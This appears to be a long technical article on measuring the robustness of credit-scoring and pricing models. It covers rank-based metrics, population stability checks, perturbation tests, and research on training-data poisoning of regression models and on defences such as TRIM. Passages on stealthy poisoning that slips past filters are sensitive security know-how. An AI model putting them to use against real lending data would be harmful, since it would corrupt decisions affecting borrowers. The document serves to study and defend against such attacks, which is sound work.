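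RGR therefore measures how much the ranking changes, whether or not the change does harm. In the example where case 5 falls to second-lowest place, suppose that cases 3 and 4 later default and the others repay. The old order had an AUC of 4/6 because it ranked case 5 above both defaults. The new order has an AUC of 1. The corruption happened to improve the ranking, but RGR is still 0.70.

### The distance between the curves

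Several papers by the Pavia group write the metric as one minus the ratio of a Cramér-von Mises distance to the Gini index. The Gini index measures how unequal the predictions are before corruption. The Cramér-von Mises distance measures how far apart two cumulative distributions are, each giving the share of cases at or below each value. The classic version squares the differences between the distributions, but the group averages their absolute values.

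The papers differ on which distributions to compare. *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers* (Chen, Giudici and colleagues, 2026) describes the metric as comparing the distributions of the two sets of predictions, as does *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a set of slides by Giudici published by the Bank of Finland. Taken literally, that would be a different metric. When cases 1 and 5 swap predictions, the values are still 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the distance is zero and the score would be 1 instead of 0.20.

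Auricchio and colleagues give a version that works. They treat the Lorenz and concordance curves as cumulative distributions, which is possible because both rise from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between them. This distance matches Cramér-von Mises exactly only if each step along the curves is weighted in proportion to the old prediction at that step. With these weights, the score is 0.68 instead of 0.70 for the case that falls to second place, and still 0.20 for the trade between cases 1 and 5.

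The difference matters mainly when comparing published scores. The open-source Python package for these metrics, safeai, calculates RGR with a function whose name refers to a weighted concordance distance, so its results may differ slightly from those of the sum formula.

### High predictions count for more

RGR uses the actual values of the old predictions but only the ranks of the new ones. This difference is hardly visible in the example because the old predictions are evenly spaced. With even spacing, RGR equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new predictions.

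Default probabilities are rarely so evenly spaced. Suppose a lender's five applicants had predicted default probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%. If the riskiest applicant falls to the second-lowest rank, RGR is 0.31, although the same change in ranks gave 0.70 with evenly spaced predictions. If instead the 1% and 4% applicants trade places and the riskiest stays at the top, RGR is 0.94, while the rank correlation is only 0.1.

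This weighting suits a fraud team that investigates only the highest scores. It suits a lender less well if its cut-off falls among the safer applicants, because corruption could reorder the applicants near the cut-off and barely lower RGR. Such a lender could calculate RGR separately for those applicants, or count how many decisions change.

The weighting also makes the score depend on how a firm expresses its old predictions. Auricchio and colleagues prove that no increasing transformation of the new predictions affects the score, but transforming the old ones can change it. Many lenders convert probabilities into points based on the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the fall of the 40% applicant to second place gives an RGR of 0.49 instead of 0.31, though every applicant has the same rank on both scales. Swapping the two lists, so that the corrupted probabilities are entered as the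 old predictions and the clean ones as the new, also changes the score, to 0.70.

### The area under the RGR curve

A single RGR score describes one level of corruption. To avoid relying on one arbitrary level, a tester can calculate RGR at increasing levels and plot the results as a curve. Giudici and Vasily Kolesnikov introduced the area under this curve, AURGR, in *SAFE AI metrics: an integrated approach* (2026), together with similar areas for accuracy and explainability. Atif and Giudici explain in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) that the three areas contribute to a combined compliance score.

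AURGR is the integral of RGR(p) from p = 0 (no corruption) to p = 1 (the most corruption in the test). Suppose the tester exchanges the highest and lowest of the five predictions, and then also the second highest and second lowest. RGR falls from 1 to 0.20 and then to 0. If these points are at p = 0, 0.5 and 1 and straight lines connect them, the area is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. Sokolov and colleagues used the same kind of tail swap on the German loan data in 21 steps, the last of which exchanged the whole lower half of each variable with the whole upper half.

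Areas from different kinds of corruption are not comparable. A tail swap can reverse the order of the predictions, so its curve can fall to 0. Random noise strong enough to mask the original data makes the order random, so its curve should level off at about 0.5. Noise also has no natural maximum, so a tester who sets p = 1 at mild noise will get an area close to 1 for almost any model.

If a user supplies a model's accuracy, the safeai software multiplies every point of the curve by it before calculating the area. A model with an area of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75 would get 0.675, and a reader could not tell whether the lower number reflected fragile predictions or inaccurate ones.

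These scores are also estimates from a limited sample. Sokolov and colleagues measure the uncertainty by resampling the test records with replacement 2,000 times and recalculating the metrics each time. For logistic regression on 300 German loans under random noise, RGR had a standard error of about 0.007. This standard error covers chance variation in the sample and the noise, but not the possibility that a real attacker would choose a more damaging corruption than the tester did.

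### Comparing values with R*²

R*² applies the familiar R² of regression to two sets of predictions. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* defines it as

R*² = 1 − Σ(old prediction − new prediction)² / Σ(old prediction − mean)²,

where the mean is that of the observed outcomes in the test sample. Identical predictions give 1. There is no lower limit, because the new predictions can be arbitrarily far from the old ones.

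The two poisoned regressions show how much R*² and RGR can differ for the same change in predictions. In both, the old predictions are 1 to 5 and the observed mean is 3, so the denominator of R*² is 10. When the last x in the training data is 15, the squared changes in the five predictions add up to 6.98, so R*² is 0.30, but RGR is 1 because the order of the predictions is unchanged. When the last x is −5, the squared changes add up to 15.2, so R*² is −0.52, and RGR is 0 because the order is reversed.

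RGR cannot detect underpricing that keeps the predictions in the same order. An insurer that relied on it would have passed the model with x = 15 as perfectly robust, despite its 15% shortfall in premiums. If an attacker or a software fault halved every premium, the score would still be 1. Giudici and Raffinetti acknowledge that RGA has the corresponding weakness, since adding a constant to every prediction leaves RGA unchanged. They recommend measures based on squared errors when the actual values matter, as they do for premiums and loan provisions.

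R*² detects a change in the level of predictions but not its direction. In the example, R*² is 0.50 whether every prediction rises by 1 or falls by 1, although the insurer overcharges by a third in the first case and undercharges by a third in the second. A uniform 20% cut gives an R*² of 0.78, which might look tolerable beside the scores above but would probably wipe out a motor insurer's profit. It therefore makes sense to report the change in total predictions alongside R*².

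Using the mean outcome in the denominator can also make a bad model look more robust. Suppose the old predictions had been 3 to 7 while the outcomes still averaged 3, so the old model overpriced by 2 on average. The denominator would then be 30 instead of 10, and the same changes in predictions would give an R*² of 0.77 instead of 0.30. Using the mean of the old predictions avoids this problem.

RGR and R*² are also on different scales. If corruption only rearranges a set of evenly spaced predictions, R*² equals 4 × RGR − 3. A random order then gives an R*² of −1 on average, and a full reversal gives −3. In the tail swap on bank employees' salary growth, RGR was 0.76 and R*² was 0.04. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* attributes this gap to the greater robustness of rank-based statistics. Most of the gap may come from the different scales, because the formula converts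 an RGR of 0.76 into an R*² of about 0.04. The conversion is only rough here, since predicted salary growth is unlikely to be evenly spaced.

### Measures that need outcomes and measures that do not

Measuring the change in a model's AUC after corruption requires observed outcomes. So does measuring the change in mean squared error, or in the Brier score, its equivalent for predicted probabilities. Lenders care most about whether the model has become worse, and these measures can show that, but only once loans have matured. As Atif and Giudici point out, lenders usually lack outcomes for rejected applicants, so these measures provide little information about applicants whom the original model rejected but the corrupted model would accept.

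A firm can calculate RGR, rank correlation and the mean squared change in predictions from the two lists of predictions alone. The mean squared change is the numerator of R*² divided by the number of cases. R*² also requires the mean outcome, unless the firm uses the mean of the old predictions instead. The firm can calculate all these measures on the day it retrains a model, and can include rejected applicants.

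Of the measures that use only predictions, Spearman's rank correlation gives equal weight to shifts at any point in the order, so it complements RGR where high predictions dominate. Like RGR, it does not detect underpricing that keeps the order. The mean squared change is in squared units of the predictions, such as squared pounds. This makes it harder to compare across products than R*² but easier to translate into money, since its square root gives the typical change in pounds.

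The AUC can also stay the same while many individual predictions change. If two applicants who would both repay swap places in the ranking, and the cut-off lies between them, the AUC does not change, but one of them loses a loan. RGR would fall, though perhaps only slightly.

*Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* proposes using the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether two sets of forecasts differ significantly in accuracy, to turn R*² into an alarm. At the usual 5% level, a test statistic above 1.96 would prompt someone to investigate. The standard test uses forecast errors, so it requires known outcomes. With a large enough portfolio, it would also flag differences too small to matter, so a firm would still have to decide how large a change to tolerate.

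### One model or two

RGR and R*² do not depend on where the two lists of predictions come from. Chen and colleagues note that the lists may come from different data or from different models, and the basic RGR function in safeai accepts any two lists of the same length. A firm can therefore make two quite different comparisons:

- **Input manipulation:** score clean records with the trained model, alter the records, and score them again with the same model.
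- **Training-data poisoning:** score a trusted reference sample, a set of records known to be clean, with the old model and then with the retrained one.

Measuring training-data poisoning requires comparing two models, but the safeai functions that draw RGR curves and calculate their areas all alter the inputs of one trained model. To measure poisoning, a user has to retrain the model separately on the poisoned data and pass the predictions of both models to the basic function.

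The regression example shows how little one comparison reveals about the other. The table applies the same three changes first to the data that the clean model scores and then to the data from which a least-squares regression learns:

| Change | RGR, scored data altered | R*², scored data altered | RGR, training data altered | R*², training data altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last x becomes 15 | 1.00 | −9.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
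| Last x becomes −5 | 0.50 | −9.00 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| First and last x swapped | 0.20 | −2.20 | 0.00 | −1.56 |

Altering the last record before scoring changes that record's prediction by 10 and leaves the other four correct, which explains the very poor R*². Altering it before training changes nearly every record's prediction, but by less. With x = −5, the manipulated input moves one record to the bottom of the ranking, whereas the poisoned model reverses the whole ranking. The results also depend on the type of model. The tree trained on the swapped records has an RGR of 0.20 instead of 0.

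A low score from comparing two models does not prove poisoning. Models also change when they learn from new customers, and they should change if, say, unemployment has risen. As a baseline, a firm could look at how much RGR and R*² moved in earlier retrainings. To investigate a particular source, such as a broker, it could train the new model with and without the broker's records and compare the two versions on the reference sample. The economy would affect both versions alike, although including or removing even honest records would cause some difference.

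A high score does not rule out a targeted attack. Suppose the reference sample contains 1,000 applicants with evenly spaced predictions. If a poisoned model moves the riskiest applicant to the bottom of the ranking and leaves the others in the same order, RGR is 0.997. If that applicant is not in the sample and the attack affects nobody else, RGR is exactly 1. The largest changes in individual predictions would reveal the attack in the first case, but no metric calculated on the sample could reveal it in the second.

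## Perturbation tests on banking data, and what the metrics can detect

In a perturbation test, an analyst deliberately alters a trained model's inputs and measures how much its predictions change. Researchers have run such tests on data about bank staff, loans and credit cards. The results show how sensitive particular models are to specific changes, but a firm needs other checks to find out whether someone has tampered with its data.

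### Swapped tails in a bank's employee data

*Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* tested two models on a bank's employee records, with variables such as age, education, gender and previous experience. A linear regression predicted how much each person's salary had grown, and a logistic regression predicted whether it had at least doubled. Babaei and Giudici swapped the top 5% of observations with the bottom 5% on every variable and compared the predictions before and after.

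| Model | Accuracy before the swap | RGR | R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, salary growth | R² of 0.40 | 0.7621 | 0.0389 |
| Logistic regression, salary doubled | AUC of 0.75 | 0.7892 | 0.0593 |

Most of the gap between the two scores comes from their different scales, since a random order gives an RGR of 0.5 but an R*² of about −1. In the regression, both scores lie 52% of the way from random to unchanged predictions. In the classification, RGR lies 58% of the way and R*² 53%. A model that predicted the average outcome for everybody would get an R*² of 0, so the swap destroyed most of the model's information about individuals.

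Babaei and Giudici call this low robustness and link it to the small sample. A small sample makes such a score noisier, but there is no obvious reason for it to lower the score. The size of the swap is a better explanation. In a bell-shaped variable, the top 5% and bottom 5% of values together account for 44% of the variance. If a linear model uses a single such variable, the swap gives an RGR of about 0.65 and an R*² of about −0.76, regardless of the variable's weight or the number of records. The employee models did better, probably because variables such as gender take only a few values, so a swap changes them less. A single score from a tail swap therefore depends on the swap and the shape of the data at least as much as on the model, and is more useful for comparing two models under the same swap.

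### A compliance score on 300 German loans

Sokolov and colleagues used the German loan data to make that kind of comparison between a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They calculated curves for accuracy, explainability and robustness, and combined the three into one compliance score. With an arithmetic mean, the score is the average height of the three curves. They also tried a geometric mean, a root mean square and TOPSIS, which scores a model by its distance from an ideal result and a worst one.

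| Way of combining | Logistic regression (95% interval) | Random forest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) |
| Root mean square | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357–0.406) | 0.415 (0.394–0.438) |

The random forest scores higher in every row, though the intervals overlap or touch. The score depends more on the formula than on the model. Sokolov and colleagues propose that a model should pass if its whole interval lies above a threshold, fail if the whole interval lies below it, and otherwise count as undecided. With a threshold of 0.65, both models would pass on the root mean square, fail on the geometric mean and be undecided on the arithmetic mean. Good accuracy can offset fragile predictions in the composite, so a bank worried about corrupted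 data should look at the robustness curve by itself.

The type of corruption also affects the scores. In a parallel test on simulated requests from software agents, replacing the tail swap with random noise raised every composite by between 1.1 and 3.4 times the width of its interval. On the German loans, the logistic regression scored 0.913 when Sokolov and colleagues took the geometric mean of three single scores, with one level of noise. With full curves and the tail swap, it scored 0.535. Only part of that difference comes from the corruption, because the full curves also test the model with variables removed. Still, a supplier who could choose the test could probably determine whether its model passes.

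A sample of 300 loans can reliably detect only large falls in AUC. For the logistic regression under random noise, the standard error was 0.0294 for the AUC and 0.0069 for RGR. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall below a fixed standard, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the true fall must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.08 for the AUC and 0.02 for RGR. A sample of 300 would therefore usually miss a fall in AUC from 0.78 to 0.73, even though such a fall would matter a great deal to a lender. Detecting a fall in AUC of 0.01 would take about 20,000 loans. Comparing two models on the same loans takes fewer, because some of the sampling error cancels out.

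### Small errors in credit card data

Few real errors resemble a tail swap. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work in model risk management at the American bank Wells Fargo, study much smaller errors in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. They used data on Taiwanese credit card customers to compare a GLM, a neural network and XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees. They made 100 copies of each customer's record and added random errors to the numerical variables, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of each variable's own. They then calculated the typical change in each customer's prediction and averaged it over all customers.

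The GLM was the most stable when only the numerical variables were altered. XGBoost's predictions moved 23% more than the GLM's, and the neural network's moved 18% more. The errors in this test followed the correlations in the data, so a customer's monthly bills tended to rise or fall together. When the errors were independent, the predictions of all three models moved 10% to 15% less, because errors in related variables partly cancelled out. A fraudster who inflates several related figures consistently may therefore have more effect than one who alters them haphazardly, and the file also looks more plausible.

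The design of the noise again mattered more than the model. When Prakash and colleagues used smaller errors in ranges where many customers have similar values, the average change fell by about 70% for every model. They still preferred XGBoost, which had the highest AUC on both the original and the altered data. Stability alone is not enough to choose a model, since one that gives everybody the same prediction is perfectly stable.

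Prakash and colleagues' most useful step for security may be their search for unstable cases. They picked out the 10% of customers whose XGBoost predictions moved most and looked for variables on which these customers differed from the rest. The latest bill was one of the main differences. As the bill increased, XGBoost's predicted risk moved up and down in jagged steps, while the GLM's moved smoothly. At such steps, a small false statement can change a prediction a lot. They suggest constraints that force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a variable rises.

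### Searching for the most damaging errors

Tests with random noise measure the average effect of corrupted data, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a program that searches for that worst case. Unlike the tests above, SAVAGE corrupts the training data and retrains the model each time. It looks for a simple rule for choosing which people's records to corrupt, such as "aged 30 to 40 and earning over $50,000". An outer search tries combinations of variables for the rule, keeps the most harmful ones and extends them. An inner search tunes the ranges and the share of matching records to corrupt. SAVAGE doesn't need access to the model's formulas, but it must be able to retrain the model and measure the result.

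Targeted errors can do much more damage than random ones. On the Adult census data, Zhu and colleagues deleted values from up to 10% of the training records and then let an automated cleaning tool repair the gaps. The worst of 100 random deletions left a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.85. Two established poisoning methods reduced it to 0.83 and 0.79, and SAVAGE reduced it to 0.58. At 30%, SAVAGE reduced it to 0.46, slightly worse than a random ranking, while random deletion still gave 0.85. A bank that tested this pipeline only with random gaps would have concluded that missing data hardly mattered.

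The result also holds for lending data. Zhu and colleagues searched a 1% sample of 3.2 million American mortgage applications and found patterns that reduced the AUC by more than 0.15 on the full data. The search took less than 20 minutes.

These patterns usually depend on the response. For example, a rule might delete incomes only for high earners who repaid, which makes the remaining records misleading about the link between income and default. Applicants can't follow such a rule because they fill in the form before anyone knows the outcome, but someone with access to the lender's database could. Structured gaps can also arise without tampering. Zhu and colleagues examined over 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables and found that, for 91% of them, the other variables predicted very accurately which values were missing.

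*Robust machine learning models* (Giudici, Raffinetti and Riani, 2024) extends the forward search, a technique from robust statistics, to machine learning, and uses it to compare a linear regression with a neural network for predicting the price of Bitcoin. In a forward search, an analyst fits a model to a small set of records that agree with one another, adds the remaining records from the most to the least typical, and looks for sudden jumps in the estimates. A block of crudely poisoned records should enter late and cause a jump. Records from a genuine market crash would do the same, so the analyst still has to check whether the late records are poisoned or genuine.

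A later comparison shows that the most accurate model need not be the most robust. In *Accurate, Secure and Explainable bitcoin forecasting*, Bagheri and Giudici (2025) found that two types of neural network, CNN and LSTM, were the most robust. LSTM was also among the most accurate, but CNN by itself was not. An important difference from credit scoring is that Bitcoin price forecasts do not use data from application forms.

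### Sensitivity is not detection

A bank can't use these tests to find out whether an attack has happened. RGR and R*² compare predictions before and after a change that the tester made. If an intruder had already altered the records, the tester would mistake them for the originals and might get much the same score as on clean data. The scores also can't expose an applicant who lies about her income, because the lender has only the income she stated and so has no prediction from her true income to compare against.

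To look for changes that really occurred, lenders compare recent customers with those on whom they built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides a variable into bands and calculates the share of customers in each band, then and now:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose five income bands each held 20% of applicants when the lender built its model. If the lowest band now holds 10% and the highest 30%, with the other three unchanged, PSI is 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the customary thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis. Under these thresholds, the lender does nothing below 0.10, investigates between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model above 0.25.

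These thresholds do not depend on the number of customers. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers in ten bands, the PSI reached at least 0.25 in 24% of cases although nothing had changed. With 500 borrowers and a real shift worth 0.10, the index almost never reached 0.25, because a large sample gives an index close to its true value. A bank that acts only at the upper threshold would therefore almost always miss a shift of this size. In a portfolio of 10,000 with ten bands, chance alone produces a PSI of only about 0.001, so a bank could investigate at values far below 0.10, but it would then also have to investigate many legitimate changes. Potgieter and colleagues propose a different statistic. With it, the bank decides in advance how far any band's share may move, for example by 5 percentage points, and the alarm level depends on the sample size.

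### What each monitor misses

A tail swap only reassigns existing values to different people, so PSI is zero for every variable, but it changes the relations between variables. If income and rent both have bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.6, swapping the top and bottom 5% of incomes reduces the correlation to about 0.07. A lender that monitored correlations would notice this drop at once.

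Adding the same amount to every value has the opposite effect. PSI rises, but the ranking from a linear model stays the same. For a bell-shaped variable divided into narrow bands, PSI is about the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, adding £20,000 to each gives a PSI of about 1, which is easy to notice. Adding £6,000 gives only 0.09, which is below the threshold for investigation. With that £6,000 shift, a lender in the loan example with a fixed cut-off of 10% would accept applicants whose true probability of default was up to 11.1%.

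The rule about ranks depends on how the model uses the variable. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing, which adds one enquiry to everybody's file. People who had exactly two enquiries now count as high risk, while people who had none or one do not, so the ranking changes although nobody's true risk has changed. PSI would rise, but it cannot distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how they are measured, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, and it cannot distinguish either from an attack.

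PSI, like RGR, barely changes when an attack targets only a few people. If falsified data moves 20 out of 10,000 applicants from the lowest to the highest of ten equally populated income bands, PSI is only 0.00008.

The table applies these cases to a hypothetical lender that refits a linear scorecard with several variables to the altered data, then compares the old and new models on a trusted reference sample.

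| Change in the new training data | PSI of the variables | RGR, old and new model | R*², old and new model | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom 5% of incomes swapped | 0 | Probably falls | Falls | Correlation of income with rent |
| £20,000 added to every income | Very high | 1 | Falls | Average income from each source |
| 20 records in 10,000 falsified to favour one type of applicant | Almost 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Largest changes in individual predictions |
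| Some defaults recorded as repaid | 0 | May fall | Falls | Comparison with payment records |
| Honest change, such as more young applicants | High | Usually close to 1 | Usually close to 1 | Recent marketing and approval rules |

In the second row, RGR is 1 even though every income is false. When all incomes in the training data are £20,000 too high, the refitted model keeps the same weight on income and raises its constant to compensate. It then overestimates the risk of every accurately recorded applicant by the same amount on the scale of the weighted total, so their ranking does not change.

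The last row shows why PSI alone is a poor test for poisoning. It reacts most strongly to ordinary changes in the business, and an attacker who preserves each variable's distribution can poison the data without raising it. A high PSI with RGR and R*² close to 1 suggests that the customers have changed but the model has learned much the same relations. A PSI near zero with a sharp fall in RGR is more suspicious, because the model has changed although each variable's distribution has barely changed.

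### A check before accepting a retrained model

A lender could combine these measures into a routine without much new technology:

1. Set aside a few thousand past applicants whose details staff have verified against payslips and bureau files. Include rejected applicants and extra cases near the cut-off, and store the records where neither data suppliers nor the people who retrain the model can edit them.
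2. Before training, compare the new records with older ones separately for each broker, bureau or other source. Look at the PSI of each variable, the correlations between related variables and the default rate.
3. Score the reference sample with the old and the new model. Record RGR, R*², the change in total predicted losses, the number of decisions that change and the largest changes for individuals.
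4. If one of these figures is far outside its range in earlier retrainings, keep the old model in use and investigate before accepting the new one.

Suppose a lender retrains its model and 200 decisions change in a sample of 3,000, nearly all of them to approvals for self-employed applicants. In each of eight earlier retrainings, between 40 and 70 decisions changed. RGR might still be 0.99, but the lender can see which group to investigate because the changes are concentrated there.

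The size of the sample matters for targeted attacks. If an attack affects a type of customer who makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. A backdoor is harder to find because genuine past customers do not carry the planted pattern, so the old and new models could agree on all of them. A perturbation test becomes useful again here. The lender can alter copies of the reference records and check whether the new model reacts to a change the old one ignored. But the lender has to try the right change, and an attacker can choose from a vast number of patterns.

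Slow poisoning can also go undetected, because if each retraining moves the model only slightly, every comparison with the previous version looks normal. The lender should also compare the new model with one from several years ago, although legitimate changes also accumulate over that time.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the new model. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* assigns the operations team to track metrics after deployment, and an incident response manager or the system's owner to decide whether to escalate or roll back. It suggests recalculating the metrics whenever new training data arrive.

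### Waiting for defaults and claims

The most direct test is to compare predictions with outcomes, but this takes time. Du Pisanie and colleagues use a common definition of default, three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, so the lender has to wait a year for a full comparison. If it retrains every quarter, it will have replaced the model four times by then. The loans in the reference sample have already matured, so the lender can use them to compare the AUC of the old and new models on the day of retraining, though only for the kinds of customer it had in the past.

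Even a year later, the results may be inconclusive. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5%, of whom about five should default. If defaults are independent, ten or more customers will default by chance about 3% of the time, so the lender could hardly be sure of a problem until defaults reached twice the expected number. With 10,000 such customers, the lender would expect 500 defaults with a standard deviation of about 22, so 20 bad loans from a targeted attack would fall within normal variation.

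Insurers can wait even longer. They learn the number of accidents soon after the policy year ends, but injury claims can take years to settle, so they may discover an error in predicted frequency well before an error in predicted cost. Lenders get an early signal when borrowers miss their first payment. A group that plans to borrow and disappear will miss that payment within weeks, but a borrower who only overstated her income may pay on time for months before she falls behind.

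## Poisoning experiments on loan and regression data

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) carried out the first systematic study of data poisoning in regression, *Manipulating Machine Learning*. They planted false records in training data, refitted the model and measured its errors on clean records. One of their three datasets came from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform.

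### False loans in the training data

The Lending Club model predicted a loan's interest rate, not whether the borrower would default. Its explanatory variables included the loan's size, the borrower's state and the amount of principal paid off. A lender pricing a new loan cannot know how much the borrower will pay off, so the model is a test case rather than a realistic pricing tool.

The full dataset has 887,383 loans, but each experiment used 1,400 records, a third of them for training. Jagielski and colleagues scaled every variable from 0 to 1. They tested ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO (which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets some to zero) and a mixture of ridge and LASSO.

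The attacker adds whole records, choosing both the explanatory variables and the response from within the range of the genuine data. The planted records made up between 4% and 20% of the training set, or about 19 to 117 false loans beside some 467 genuine ones. In the strongest version, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its weights. In a weaker version, the attacker knows the variables and the type of model but has only a similar set of loans in place of the training data.

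The optimized attack is a local search on the two-level problem described earlier. It starts from copies of genuine loans with false interest rates, then adjusts their values step by step to increase the model's error. The table gives the mean squared error of the LASSO model on loans for several versions of the attack. A "mirrored" rate replaces a fairly low rate with a fairly high one, while an "extreme" rate is at the opposite end of the range.

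| False rate at the start | What the search adjusts | Where the attacker measures damage | 12% planted | 16% planted | 20% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | Explanatory variables | Training loans | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Extreme | Explanatory variables | Training loans | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Extreme | Both | Training loans | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Extreme | Both | Separate loans | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

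An error of 0.038 means that the model's predictions were typically off by 19% of the gap between the lowest and highest rates. If rates ran from 5% to 29%, that would be 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for the weakest attack in the table. Every version begins with a false response, so the experiment does not show how much damage false explanatory variables could do alone.

Poisoning degraded the loan model less than it degraded models of data with a more linear pattern. The loan model's errors were already high before the attack, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that planted records have less effect when the genuine records are widely scattered. In the worst case across all datasets, poisoning multiplied the mean squared error by 156.

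A much simpler statistical attack generates records from the averages and correlations of the genuine data, pushes their values to the limits of the range and gives them responses that contradict the model. The attacker needs only summary statistics and a way to query the model. On the LASSO loan model, this attack did 11% more damage than the best optimized attack and took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the optimized attack.

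Keeping the training data secret gave little protection. When Jagielski and colleagues designed the optimized attack using a substitute set of loans, the resulting error was 3% higher for LASSO and 10% higher for ridge regression than when they used the real training data.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on individual predictions only for doses of the blood thinner warfarin, not for loans. When 20% of the records were poisoned, the LASSO model's recommended dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. These figures do not apply to interest rates, but they show that an average error can hide very large changes for some people.

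Borrowers could not carry out these attacks, because the lender sets the interest rate. The attacker would have to be an employee or intruder who can write to the training database, or a supplier of historical loan data. For false loans to make up 4% of a training set that also contains all 887,383 genuine loans, the attacker would need about 37,000 of them. Someone might slip that many into a purchased dataset but could hardly create them through a lender's application process. The attack requires only that each scaled value stay between 0 and 1, which alone would not prevent a false record from listing a borrower in two states. A simple consistency check would catch that error.

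### How TRIM removes suspicious records

Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model to the records that agree best with one another. It needs an estimate of how many records are false, and then works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the training data, as large as the estimated number of genuine records, and fit the model to it.
2. Use that model to calculate the error for every record in the training data.
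3. Keep the records with the smallest errors, again as many as the estimated number of genuine ones, and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops falling.

TRIM kept the error of ridge and LASSO regression within 1% of the unpoisoned model's error on all three datasets. Older methods did much worse. On house prices, poisoning multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60, and switching to Huber regression roughly tripled that error.

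The random start matters, however. In the earlier example with five records, x and y both ran from 1 to 5 until someone changed the last x to 15. If TRIM looks for one false record there, its result depends on which record it happens to leave out first:

| Record left out at the start | Record left out at the end | Final slope |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | x = 1 | 0.18 |
| x = 2 | x = 1 | 0.18 |
| x = 3 | x = 4 | 0.24 |
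| x = 4 | x = 4 | 0.24 |
| x = 15 (false) | x = 15 (false) | 1.00 |

Only one start in five leads to the correct slope of 1. From the others, TRIM discards a genuine record because the false record again has a small residual. A user could run TRIM from many starts and keep the result with the smallest error, which in this example is the correct line. With thousands of records, though, almost every random subset contains false records.

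Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best possible subset, which TRIM may not find. If there are α false records for each genuine one, the model's mean squared error on a fraction 1 − α of the genuine records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. With 20 false records for every 100 genuine ones, the limit is 1.25 times the clean model's loss, but it applies to only 80 of the genuine records. The other 20 could all belong to self-employed borrowers, and the model could misprice their loans badly without violating the guarantee.

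### Attacks that stay close to honest data

The false responses in these attacks lay far from the fitted line, so their large errors made them easy to filter out. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied an attacker who also wants to avoid detection. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how the attacker weighs damage against staying unnoticed, with 1 meaning that only damage counts. At 0.1, the false records differ from the clean model's predictions by about as much as honest records typically do.

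An attacker who wants false records to go unnoticed must control many more of them to have the same effect. Suppose that honest interest rates typically differ from a lender's predictions by 3 percentage points. If 20% of the loans to self-employed borrowers are false and have rates 15 points too high, the group's average rises by 3 points, but each false loan stands out. If the false rates are only 3 points too high, each loan looks ordinary, but the average rises by just 0.6 points. To raise it by 1.2 points with such loans, the attacker would have to falsify 40% of the group.

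Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on data about Lending Club interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The loan experiment used 3,361 training records with 88 variables. The attacker replaced up to 45% of the records, changing both explanatory variables and responses. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence.

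Stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models, but adding a defence often made the results worse. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which discards records with an unusually large influence on the model's weights. Even against the openly damaging attack, some of these defences helped only when the share of false records was low, for instance below 15%, and increased the error at higher shares. Against the stealthiest attack, most made the model worse. On the loan data, they protected a small neural network even less well than a linear model.

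A defence that filters out records with large errors can backfire because false records that are consistent with one another gradually pull the model toward them. Once false records exceed a certain share of the data, genuine records have larger errors than false ones, so the filter removes the genuine ones. In an artificial example with one explanatory variable, TRIM began to miss false records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number.

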